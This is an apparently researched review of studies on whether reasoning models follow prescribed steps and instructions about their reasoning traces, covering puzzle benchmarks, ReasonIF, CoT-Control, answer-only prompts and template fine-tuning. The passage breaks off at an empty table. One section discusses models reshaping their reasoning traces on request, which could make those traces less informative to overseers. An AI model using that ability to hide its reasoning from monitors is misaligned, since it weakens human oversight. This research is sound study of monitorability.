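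Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also allowed models to do far more in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models tested could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. The researchers scored only the total, and numbers can be added in any order, so the result shows that a model can do a lot of simple work but not that it followed a prescribed sequence.

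### Puzzles with the algorithm supplied

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) raised the same question about skipped and failed steps in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks. Accuracy began to collapse at around seven or eight disks. The models still failed at roughly the same point when the prompt included a complete algorithm for the puzzle. The result was similar for Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces in a row have to change places.

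The researchers concluded that the models had trouble executing steps as well as finding them. But the experiment is weaker evidence about whether models follow instructions than it looks. The sentence after the algorithm in the prompt began "You can use this algorithm as a scratchpad", which permitted the model to follow the algorithm but didn't require it. The algorithm for Checker Jumping was a trial-and-error search, so a model that followed it would still have had to explore dead ends. The accuracy score depended on the list of moves, which doesn't show whether the model used the algorithm.

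Some critics argued that the models had chosen not to write out such long solutions. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) quoted model output that broke off "to avoid making this too long", and reported that several models could write a program that solved the puzzle with 15 disks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Lawsen described this paper as a joke filled with errors, so it is weak evidence on its own.

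Lawrence Chan's more careful reply, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), supports the same point. Chan repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With nine or more disks, the model wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then gave a wrong solution without working through it. The model clearly skipped steps, but a program that grades only the moves gives this attempt the same score as one that went wrong halfway.

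Other failures look more like real attempts. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, long before the models could run out of space. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length can't be the whole explanation. The critics were right that some of the original versions of a third puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. On solvable versions, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs of travellers.

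Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, separated choosing a move from carrying it out. They gave the model the best strategy, asked for one move at a time, and had it write the new position after each move. In Checker Jumping, OpenAI's o4-mini mostly made errors in writing the new position. It attempted its hardest steps but typically left one piece out of a long row of the same colour.

These errors were not independent either. Most positions caused almost no errors, but on the larger boards a few caused them more than half the time. Voting among repeated attempts did not fix this, because o4-mini kept making the same mistake at the same position. With voting, it solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces on each side and none with 13. Voting worked much better in the Tower of Hanoi, where errors were rare at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues,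 2025) gave each move to a separate model call and used voting to complete a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake.

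## Instructions about how to write the reasoning, or to leave it out

Users may ask a model to write its reasoning in French, in under 80 words or in a format that software can read, or to show no reasoning at all. Unlike the arithmetic procedures, which prescribed calculations, these instructions leave the steps open, but a program can easily check whether the model followed most of them. An experimenter can also give the same instruction once for the reasoning trace and once for the reply, and compare how often the model obeys.

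### Six instructions for the trace

*ReasonIF*, an October 2025 benchmark from researchers at Together AI and Stanford, makes this comparison. It has 300 questions, each with one instruction about the reasoning, drawn from five existing collections: GSM8K's word problems, two levels of American maths competition (AMC and the harder AIME), school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). The last column of the table gives the approximate score a model would get if the instruction had no effect on its reasoning, which follows from the benchmark's design.

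| Instruction | Questions | Score for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason only in a given language | 52 | 27% if the model always reasons in English |
| Stay under a given number of words | 53 | 20% for one model, usually less for the others |
| End with a given disclaimer | 49 | 0% |
| Write the reasoning as JSON | 47 | 0% |
| Use only capital letters | 43 | 0% |
| Use no commas | 56 | Close to 0% |

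A program checks the traces, mostly by searching for exact strings or patterns, and a language-identification tool checks the first type. A trace either passes or fails, so a single comma breaks the instruction against commas.

A fixed word limit would be trivial for a terse model and nearly impossible for a wordy one. The researchers therefore ran the questions without any instruction and set the limit at the 20th percentile of the traces' word counts, separately for each collection. A model that ignores the limit should then pass about 20% of the time, so only a score well above 20% is evidence that it followed the instruction.

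According to the paper's main text, every model had its own limits, but according to the appendix, all the limits came from GPT-OSS-120B. This open model from OpenAI typically wrote the shortest traces of the six models tested. If the appendix is right, only GPT-OSS-120B would score exactly 20% by ignoring the limit. The other models usually write more, so they would score lower.

A model that always reasons in English would pass 14 of the 52 language cases even if it ignored the instruction, because English is the required language in those cases. If it also ignored the other five types of instruction and wrote traces as short as those of GPT-OSS-120B, it would pass about 25 of the 300 questions, or 8%.

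### Compliance in the trace and in the reply

In the first test, the prompt told the model to format its reasoning according to the rule. In the second, the model had to write its reasoning again between two tags in the visible reply and apply the rule there. Both scores are therefore for reasoning text and differ only in where that text appears in the output.

On average, the six models complied in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of replies. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, complied in 25.0% of traces and 78.7% of replies. The average for traces is only about twice what a model could score by ignoring every instruction. The scores for replies show that the models could usually understand and follow the instructions.

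The averages combine very different results. None of the six models ever followed the instructions to write their reasoning traces in JSON or in capital letters, yet GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON instruction in 75% of its replies. The models did best on the language instruction, which DeepSeek-R1 followed every time. All six scored above 27% on it, but a score close to 27% may mean only that the model always reasoned in English.

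Models might fail to follow instructions about their reasoning because the prompt doesn't specify which part of the output counts as "reasoning". To test this, the researchers gave three models a prompt that named the tags around the reasoning trace, but compliance did not change significantly.

The models also complied less often on collections where they were less accurate. The correlation between accuracy and compliance in the trace across the five collections averaged 0.78 over the models, ranging from 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.99 for GPT-OSS-20B. Harder problems need longer traces, which give a model more chances to break a rule. After the researchers adjusted for length, the correlation was still at least 0.60 for four of the models, but it fell to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1. Each correlation uses only five data points, so the link with difficulty is plausible but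 not well established.

Harder problems also seem to reduce compliance in the reply, not just in the trace. For Qwen3-235B, the gap in compliance between reply and trace was 69.8 points on GSM8K and 26.2 on AIME, so compliance must have dropped much more in the reply than in the trace as the problems got harder.

When a trace broke the rule, the researchers showed it to the model, pointed out that the model had not followed the instructions, and asked the question again. This raised compliance by 16.6 points on average, though no model reached 45%. The retry could not lower the score, because the researchers kept every trace that passed the first time. The gain was largest for the word limit, but some of it probably had little to do with following the instructions, because models often reasoned about the conversation so far on the second attempt and wrote less.

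### Fine-tuning on edited traces

The researchers then tried to train the missing behaviour into GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models. They had it answer questions from another collection and edited its reasoning traces to obey an instruction. Simple rules were enough for the instructions about capitals, commas, disclaimers and JSON. GPT-4o translated or shortened traces, and a program cut the shortened ones further. After editing, 95% of the traces complied. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples gave the following results on the benchmark.

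| | Starting model | After 238 examples | After 953 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that complied | 11% | 27% | 44% |
| Correct answers | 77% | 73% | 68% |

The starting model scored 11%, barely above the 8% a model could get by ignoring every instruction, so the training clearly had an effect, but it varied by instruction. After 238 examples, compliance rose from zero to 35% for capital letters, but only to 14% for the disclaimer and 9% for JSON. Faulty examples can't explain those two low scores, because every edited trace of both types complied.

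Compliance with the word limit fell at first and reached 38% only after training on all 953 examples. The examples may have contributed to the low compliance, since 28% of the edited traces still exceeded their limit.

Accuracy fell more as the amount of training increased. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, because the training questions differed from the test questions. They present the method as a promising direction rather than a solution.

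This kind of editing changes only the form of a trace. Capitalizing a solution, for example, leaves its steps unchanged, but teaching a model to perform a prescribed step requires examples that include that step. The benchmark also tested the same six types of instruction that the model had trained on, so the improvement might not extend to other types.

A later experiment addressed that doubt. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fine-tuned four open models on 240 edited traces each, using the same six types. Average compliance on a second test suite rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. One instruction, to use capital letters, is very similar in both suites, but leaving it out reduced the average gain only from 5.9 points to 5.0.

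Nishimura-Gasparian takes the small amount of training as a sign that fine-tuning drew out an ability the models already had. Compliance was still low in absolute terms after fine-tuning, and was generally lower when the models reasoned more. As in the first experiment, the models followed some instructions less well after fine-tuning. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B kept its reasoning under 43 words before fine-tuning but exceeded the limit afterwards.

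### Newer models

The second suite, OpenAI's CoT-Control, contains more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning trace, such as using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to each sentence. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, reports compliance rates between 0.1% and 15.4% for 13 reasoning models. Larger models did somewhat better, and models that reasoned for longer did worse.

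Those figures are out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares three of the company's models on the question-answering part of the suite. To control for length, it compares traces of similar length. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Compliance rose in all three question sets and for all eight types of instruction.

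The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found an increase, but its compliance rates were much higher. In its evaluation, Astra followed the constraint in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. The rate evidently depends heavily on the test. Even in this test, compliance fell considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

One physics problem from the system card shows the change. The models were told to alternate capital and lowercase letters throughout the trace. GPT-5.5 Thinking used ordinary capitalization and spent much of its trace considering whether and how to obey. GPT-5.6 Sol also began with ordinary capitalization, then switched from prose to a calculation mostly in symbols. Astra alternated the letters from the first word and worked through the problem in that style. All three chose the correct answer.

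Other developers' models vary just as widely. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) tested several open models on eight instructions from the two suites. GLM-5.2 averaged 50.0% compliance, while Qwen3-32B averaged 7.8% and Olmo-3.1-32B-Think 2.9%. The 2025 finding that reasoning models fail to follow instructions in their traces therefore now holds for only some models.

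Reinforcement learning can apparently raise or lower compliance. OpenAI tracked a version of Olmo 3 that goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on maths, and the model's compliance fell more than tenfold during that training. Astra's compliance increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still looking for the cause of this increase, but is fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on the content of the traces. It also reports that as compliance rose, Astra got better at solving problems without written reasoning.

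This correlation may arise because a model that depends less on its trace to reach the answer has more freedom in how it writes the trace. The system card does not test this, and the two abilities could have grown together for some other reason.

### Told to give only the answer

An instruction to leave out the reasoning is even simpler, because there is nothing to format. Lei and colleagues tested this instruction on six models. They split each reply into the final answer and any text before it, then applied three measures to the text before the answer.

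The strictest measure is the Empty-Thinking Rate, the percentage of replies that contain an answer in the required format and nothing else of substance. A reply of "The correct answer is: B" does not count, even though its first four words contain no reasoning.

The second measure, Question–Pre-answer Relevance, scores how closely the text before the answer relates to the question. A separate model converts the question and the text into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if there is no text. A high score doesn't prove that the text contains reasoning, since text that only restates the question can also score high.

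The Explicit Inference Rate is the percentage of all replies in which the judging model, GPT-5.5, finds an inference step before the answer, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. In a reply to 42 + 79, "40 + 70 is 110 and 2 + 9 is 11" would count as inference, but "We need to add two numbers" would not.

Five people checked a sample of 600 replies for whether each one contained inference, and on average they agreed with GPT-5.5 on 98.8% of them. Agreement was automatic for 198 of these replies because they had no text to judge. On the remaining 402, average agreement was about 98%.

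DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned on 99.9% of open-ended questions, but this did not violate its instructions. The researchers had switched off its thinking mode, but they asked it only to put the final answer in a box and did not tell it to leave out its reasoning.

A strict prompt, "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning," tested whether the models would leave out their reasoning. On open-ended maths problems, an average of roughly 40% of replies gave only the answer, and accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, but results varied widely between the five models included. The averages exclude the sixth model, Gemini-3-Flash, because its thinking could be set to a minimum but not switched off. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, compared with thinking switched off and no strict prompt.

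| Model | GSM8K: answer-only replies | GSM8K: change in accuracy | MATH: answer-only replies | MATH: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

GPT-5.4 followed the instruction almost every time, and two of the Qwen models almost never did. No model was close to the 40% average on both sets of problems. Accuracy dropped considerably in the models that obeyed, but not in those that disregarded the instruction. Size does not explain the pattern, since the smallest and largest Qwen models behaved alike and the middle one did not.

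The kind of question made a large difference too. The next table gives the share of replies with explicit inference across the whole study.

| Type of question | Thinking switched off | Thinking off and strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

On multiple-choice questions, the strict prompt made the models leave out most of their visible reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 11.3 points among the five models, but usually by far less, so a good part of that reasoning was apparently unnecessary.

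The three types of question came from different benchmarks, so the researchers also rewrote the same numerical problems in all three forms and gave them to Qwen3-32B, with thinking switched off and no strict prompt. The model gave only the answer 10.5% of the time when the question was multiple-choice, 62.5% of the time when the question proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, and never when the question was open-ended.

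Accuracy was 77.8% on multiple-choice questions, 78.9% on yes-or-no questions, and 52.6% on open-ended questions. A guess is right more often with two possible answers than with four or more, so more of the correct yes-or-no answers may have been guesses.

### Need and habit

The models that wrote out their calculations despite being told not to may have needed them to find the answer. The models that followed the instructions lost accuracy, which supports this explanation, but it doesn't account for all the results.

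In another test, they began the reply themselves with "The answer is" and an opened answer box, so that the model had to answer at once. On open-ended problems, Qwen3-4B filled in the box and then wrote explicit inference outside it in 98.9% of its replies. This later text could not change the answer that counted, which was right in only 18.6% of cases. Across all types of question, the model put something different in a later box in 18% of its replies, so it was sometimes correcting itself.

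The two larger Qwen models usually stopped after the box, even though they too were mostly wrong. Therefore, not all models with reasoning training tend to keep reasoning after the answer.

The failures in *ReasonIF* are harder to explain as cases where a model had to break the instruction to solve the problem. A model seems unlikely to need commas or lowercase letters for a maths problem, and the same models could follow these rules when they wrote their reasoning in the reply. They were best at following the instruction to reason in another language, even though translating every step may take more effort.

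Misunderstanding the instruction does not explain these failures well either. In a transcript from Nishimura-Gasparian, GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its trace that it should reason in French, but then did not do so. OpenAI found that models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and continued to break it.

Van Deventer and colleagues measured the habit more directly by looking at how traces begin. Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B-Think gave "Okay" a probability of more than 99% as the first word without an instruction about the trace, and still above 98% with one. The instruction made a compliant first word more likely, but far from likely enough to replace "Okay". Preventing the usual opening raised average compliance considerably, although it remained low, which shows that the opening itself contributes to noncompliance.

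In both cases, a model keeps responding in its usual way after being instructed to change. One model keeps its trace in the usual form, and the other keeps writing out its solution in the reply. Leaving out the calculation makes many answers worse, so ignoring that instruction can improve a model's answers. As far as anyone has shown, writing the trace in capitals does much less harm, yet none of the six models did it in 2025.

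Neither study compared a model before and after reasoning training, so neither proves that the training created the habit. The Olmo 3 run, in which compliance fell tenfold, is better evidence that it did, but it involved one small model trained only on maths.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to prescribed steps. Most of the instructions concern the form of the whole text, and a model that can't write only in capital letters may still carry out a check when asked. The disclaimer is the closest to a step, because the model has to do a particular thing at a particular point. In a similar example from Nishimura-Gasparian, GPT-OSS-120B had to put a set sentence at both the start and the end of its trace. It wrote the sentence only at the start before fine-tuning, and in both places afterward.

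### Whether models should comply in the trace

*ReasonIF* treats low compliance as a defect. If users could decide how a model reasons, they could get the trace in a language they read, limit its length, or require a structured list of steps and cited evidence. A program could then check the trace for consistency, which would make the model easier to audit. The paper also expects better compliance to reduce undesirable shortcuts and make models more resistant to malicious prompts, but it doesn't test either claim.

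The case for auditing is strongest when the instruction concerns content, because a trace can meet a formatting rule and be no easier to examine. To produce training examples for the JSON instruction, Nishimura-Gasparian placed the entire trace in a single field. A program can read such a file, but the text inside is still unstructured. Following an instruction also doesn't make the reasoning faithful.

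OpenAI prefers low compliance, because a reasoning trace is more likely to stay informative to the people overseeing the model if the model can't easily reshape it on request.

Evidence so far suggests that this disagreement is partly about different kinds of instruction. Van Deventer and colleagues compared twelve models and found that those better at adding to their reasoning or changing its style mostly had more informative traces, while those better at leaving things out often had less informative ones. With only twelve models, the associations are loose, and they varied with the test of informativeness. Both suites combine all the instructions into one compliance score for their headline figures, and these associations are a reason not to.

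Most prescribed steps add something to the trace, such as a list of quantities or a check, so following them need not make the trace less informative. But the only additions in this study were sentence numbers and set markers, so it is still unknown whether the same holds for steps with content of their own.

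## Teaching a reasoning template with worked examples

Sentence numbers and set markers are easy to add to a trace, but the steps that users prescribe usually have content of their own. One way to teach a model such steps is to fine-tune it on many examples in which they are written out. The examples follow a template, a fixed series of steps for every problem of a certain kind.

### A template for scientific hypotheses

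The template in *CrossTrace* is for proposing research ideas. The model receives a description of existing knowledge in a field and an assumption to challenge. It should produce three to six reasoning steps, a core insight, called the "spark", stated in a few words, a hypothesis, and a way to test it.

Claude Sonnet 4 extracted the examples from the introductions and discussions of biomedical and AI preprints, and attached a quotation from the paper to every step. The researcher used 1,180 of the 1,389 examples to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which took about 45 minutes on one processor. The researcher trained a second version on both these examples and HypoGen, an older collection of computer science hypotheses. The table compares the models on 50 HypoGen test cases. Quality and similarity are scored on a scale where 1 is best.

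| | Starting model | Tuned on CrossTrace | Tuned on CrossTrace and HypoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with every part of the template | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality, judged by GPT-4o | 0.828 | 0.912 | 0.968 |
| Quality, judged by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.716 | 0.849 | 0.888 |
| Similarity of the spark to the original paper's | 0.221 | Not reported | 0.620 |

The jump from 0% to 100% may not reflect a huge improvement in following instructions, because the starting model may never have been told which parts its answer had to contain. It received the same system prompt and input format as the tuned models, but the system prompt asks only for a novel hypothesis with step-by-step reasoning and doesn't name the required parts. Unless the rest of the input listed them, the starting model had to guess a format that the tuned models had seen in every training example, so a score of 0% was almost inevitable.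 The study doesn't include a fairer baseline, in which the prompt spelled out the template or gave a worked example to copy.

The starting model also seems not to have done everything the prompt did request. In a case about predicting kidney disease in underserved populations, it wrote a single paragraph that restated the prompt and suggested more diverse datasets. The tuned model identified a gap, went through four steps, and reached a specific hypothesis. According to the paper, the two models differed in the same way in other fields.

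The change in quality is harder to judge. The largest gains come from the version also trained on HypoGen, which had four times as many training records. The starting model's sparks may have scored low on similarity partly because some outputs contained no spark. Three experts gave a tuned model's hypotheses an average of 3.84 out of 5 overall, but they didn't rate any from the starting model, so the evidence of improvement comes from the AI judges and the similarity scores.

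A complete structure also doesn't show that the steps are sound. The researcher checked 678 steps in the training data and found support in the source papers for all but two. The researcher did not report a similar check of the steps the tuned models wrote.

### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model to make the text of the examples more probable. If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the desired output, the loss for one example is

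L = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

During this training, the model predicts each token of the worked example instead of writing its own answer. At each position, it uses the prompt and the example's earlier tokens to assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position depends on the probability of the token that actually follows. If that token starts a "Verification" heading, the loss is about 4.6 when the model gives it a probability of 1%, and 0.01 when the probability is 99%. The training program then changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the total loss, and moves on to other examples.

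When a worked example includes a step the model would have skipped, the loss is high where the step begins, because the model assigned a higher probability to something else there, such as the final verdict. Training makes the model more likely to begin the step, but the loss has no term for whether the model carried it out. A token in the step's heading counts as much as a token in the reasoning under it.

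Headings and stock phrases are also much easier to learn, because they recur in every example. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) uses this difference to separate them from reasoning tokens. When the researchers paired each input with the output of a different example, the stock phrases stayed as predictable as before, but the reasoning tokens became less predictable. So a model can learn the phrases without using the problem.

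This helps to explain how ten examples could be enough in *STRIVE* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct a template for checking claims against evidence. One claim in the paper is that the defending champion in the men's singles at the 2013 badminton world championships was Chinese and came from the Wuhan region. To follow the template, a model splits this into two smaller claims, identifies the champion as Lin Dan, cites the evidence for that, and then checks each smaller claim separately. The evidence confirms that he is Chinese but doesn't mention Wuhan, so the second smaller claim fails, and so does the whole claim.

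The researchers wrote ten such chains by hand and trained the model on them for ten passes, changing only 0.1% of its parameters. They then had the trained model check 600 more claims and kept the chains that reached the right verdict and passed an automatic format check. Finally, they trained the original model on those chains and the first ten.

On claims that required two pieces of evidence, the final model scored 76.1 on a measure that combines precision and recall for both verdicts. The starting model scored 63.8 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. On claims that required four pieces, the final model scored 68.5 and the starting model scored 57.5. Most of the gain came from the ten handwritten chains, since the second round of training improved the scores by only 1.6% and 4.4%. Putting chains from the same handwritten set in the prompt helped less, with scores of 69.7 and 59.6.

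Gong and colleagues suggest that so few examples are enough because keywords such as "Verification:" activate reasoning abilities the model already has. Once the model has written the heading, a verification is the most likely continuation, so training mainly has to teach the model to write the heading.

The scores measure verdicts, though, not how often the model produced the full structure. Leaving out the format check lowered the score by at most 1.6 points, so either most chains already had the right structure or training on the defective ones did little harm. On the hardest group, removing the step that splits claims lowered the score by 4.5 points, but removing the requirement to cite and check evidence lowered it by only 0.3. A model could therefore have skipped citing and checking evidence with little effect on its score.

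A few examples aren't always enough to teach a form, as the low JSON scores after fine-tuning in the ReasonIF experiment show.

### Form with and without substance

Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, wanted reasoning models to end each step of a trace with a short conclusion. Ideally, they write, they would have just asked for this, but they found publicly available reasoning models poor at following instructions. They don't report how often the models complied, so their assessment is an impression, although it agrees with the low compliance that other researchers measured in 2025.

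The researchers turned to training instead. They took a million traces of mathematical reasoning and cut them wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Hmm" suggested a new step. Each piece became a "try" block, and another model, Llama-70B-Instruct, summarised it in an "outcome" block. They fine-tuned two models on these structured traces and compared them with the same models tuned on the original traces. With the added structure, Llama-Nemotron-8B averaged 73.6% accuracy across seven maths benchmarks, compared with 71.0% without it. A version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 68.7% with the structure and 63.6% without it.

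The researchers then tested whether the content of the conclusions mattered by replacing every token inside the outcome blocks with a meaningless mask symbol and training Llama-Nemotron-8B again. It scored 72.2%, so nearly half of the gain remained. The model did better with real conclusions, but almost all of the difference comes from three more correct answers on two small sets of competition problems, which is weak evidence that it benefited from what the conclusions said.

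Another experiment gives better evidence that the conclusions had substance. After training the model further, the researchers deleted each try block as soon as the model had written its outcome, so the model had to continue from its conclusions. Average accuracy fell from 73.6% to 67.2%, a modest loss given how much text was deleted. The conclusions must have preserved much of what the model needed, though not necessarily in words. The model computed its internal values for those tokens while it could still read the deleted work, so these values can carry information that the text leaves out.

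In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged training examples to find out what a model learns from them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces with correct answers, and on altered versions of the set. The table gives the average accuracy on four maths benchmarks.

| Training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% |
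| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed, with their sentences | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

The researchers conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. The first claim is well supported. Shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit of training, even though each step was intact, and deleting or replacing steps left the model worse than before.

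The second half of that claim is too strong, because performance collapses when all the digits are random. When 70% of digits are replaced at random, the correct digit still appears about 37% of the time, because 30% of digits are unchanged and about 7% are replaced with the correct digit by chance. Each wrong digit appears only about 7% of the time, so the correct digit is still the best prediction and the model can learn it from the noisy examples. When all digits are replaced, every digit is equally likely, and the model can't learn which one is correct. Models apparently tolerate many errors in content as long as the correct pattern is still the most common one.

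After training on the damaged examples, the model also clearly imitated the wording of reasoning in some cases without the reasoning itself. When the steps had been shuffled, it began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although it had not yet written anything to reconsider. When the steps came from other problems, it sometimes announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". When two thirds of the steps had been deleted, it used words like "Wait" 45 times as often as the starting model and was less accurate.

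Good examples can also improve the substance of the steps. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on logic problems with known proofs, written either in plain language or in one of three symbolic styles. They then evaluated every step in the models' solutions. The table shows the share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solutions in which every step met a given criterion.

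| | Every step valid | Every step used later | Every step a single inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, examples in the prompt | 4.5% | 17.4% | 1.6% |
| Tuned on plain-language solutions | 40.9% | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| Tuned on structured symbolic solutions | 35.0% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

The share of fully valid solutions rose from 4.5% to 40.9%, and headings alone could not have caused that increase. The style of the examples also affected the steps, since symbolic solutions taught the model to make one inference at a time. But the tuned models included unnecessary steps more often, which suggests that a model can learn to write valid steps without learning which ones the problem needs. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, training on plain-language solutions reduced the share of solutions without unnecessary steps from 35.1% to 5.4%.

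### Following instructions or reproducing a template

A fine-tuned model that produces every prescribed step may have learned either to follow instructions about steps or to write one template whenever it is given a certain kind of problem.

The training method favours the second explanation. In their training prompt, Gong and colleagues ask for a verdict and "the reasoning chain" without describing the template, so the model could only have learned the steps from the examples. Listing the steps in the prompt would not help much if the list were always the same, because a model that ignored the list and memorised the template would achieve the same loss as one that used the list.

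Learning one way of reasoning also doesn't seem to improve instruction following in general. Li and colleagues ran a separate instruction-following benchmark on six versions of their model, all tuned on undamaged traces. The model scored 78.7% before tuning, and the tuned versions scored between 70.6% and 78.4%.

Instruction tuning also relies on examples, but the resulting models can carry out requests that weren't in their training data. Its examples cover many different requests, so a model has to use the prompt to predict the response. The variety of the examples may therefore matter more than the training method.

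*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this view with experiments on a card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. When the instructions changed, models tuned with one fixed prompt kept producing the outputs they had learned. Performance on unseen variants improved markedly when the researchers varied the rules during training and stated the current rule in each prompt. In the card game, for example, the face cards stood for different numbers in different examples. These variants changed rules or vocabulary, which is simpler than requiring a new series of reasoning steps, but the results show that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to use the instruction.

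Rewording the instruction is not enough to show whether a model follows it or writes the same template whatever the prompt. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) uses unseen paraphrases of a single training instruction to compare models before and after tuning. This is a useful test of robustness, but a model that ignored the prompt and always wrote the template would pass it.

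Prescribing a new template at evaluation can show whether a tuned model has learned something general about instructions or only reproduces its training template. Suppose a model was tuned to check claims by splitting them into numbered parts. An experimenter could tell it to give the best evidence against a claim, then the best evidence for it, and then a verdict. If the tuned model follows these steps more often than the starting model, it has learned something general about instructions. If it still splits the claim into numbered parts, it is reproducing its template. A smaller change would keep the familiar template but tell the model to leave out one step.

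*CrossTrace* evaluated its models on new papers, Gong and colleagues on new claims, and Sarwar and colleagues on new maths problems, but all three studies used only the template from training.

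## Coding agents given a four-phase plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, comes closer to such a test because the researchers changed the steps that the models were supposed to follow. They told four models to fix software problems according to a plan, then dropped phases, added phases, changed the order, or left out the plan altogether. They did no training of their own.

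In the standard four-phase plan, the agent navigates the code to find the relevant files, reproduces the bug by writing a test that fails because of it, patches the code, and validates the patch by running that test and writing more. The researchers used SWE-agent, a program that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands. SWE-agent puts the plan in the model's standing instructions but does not enforce it.

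Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An attempt succeeds if the patched code passes tests that the agent did not write. The four models were GPT-5 mini, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3, and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model. All date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently. The final version of the study covers eight plan settings and 21,120 trajectories, including repeat runs (an earlier version had 16,991).

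### Scoring an attempt against the plan

A program sorts an agent's actions into phases, which gives a sequence such as navigate, reproduce, patch, validate, patch, validate. It then calculates three measures, each with a maximum of 1.

- Phases covered: the number of prescribed phases that appear at least once, divided by the number prescribed.
- Order kept: the largest number of phases that first appear in the prescribed order relative to each other, divided by the number prescribed. An agent may return to a phase later without losing points.
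- No extra phases: the number of prescribed phases, divided by the number of different phases that are in the plan, in the trajectory or in both.

The overall compliance score is their geometric mean, the cube root of the three measures multiplied together.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent reads files for three steps, edits the code and submits the patch. It covers two of the four phases, so it scores 0.5 for coverage. It also scores 0.5 for order, because only two phases appear in order, and 1 on the third measure, because it adds no extra phases. Its compliance is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or about 0.63.

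In another example, the agent spends four steps trying to reproduce the bug before it looks through the code, then patches and validates. It scores 1 for coverage but 0.75 for order, because navigation comes too late while the other three phases are in the right order. It scores 1 on the third measure, so its compliance is about 0.91. Neither agent fixed its issue.

Omitting a phase lowers the score more than misplacing one, because a missing phase reduces both coverage and order. Leaving out one phase lowers the score to about 0.83, while adding one lowers it only to 0.93. The score does not measure how well an agent carries out a phase, so a useless test can earn full credit, although a heading alone earns none.

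### Four models with the standard plan

The table shows average scores under the standard plan. The first number in each pair is for attempts that resolved the issue, and the second is for attempts that did not.

| Model | Phases covered | Order kept | No extra phases | Compliance | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
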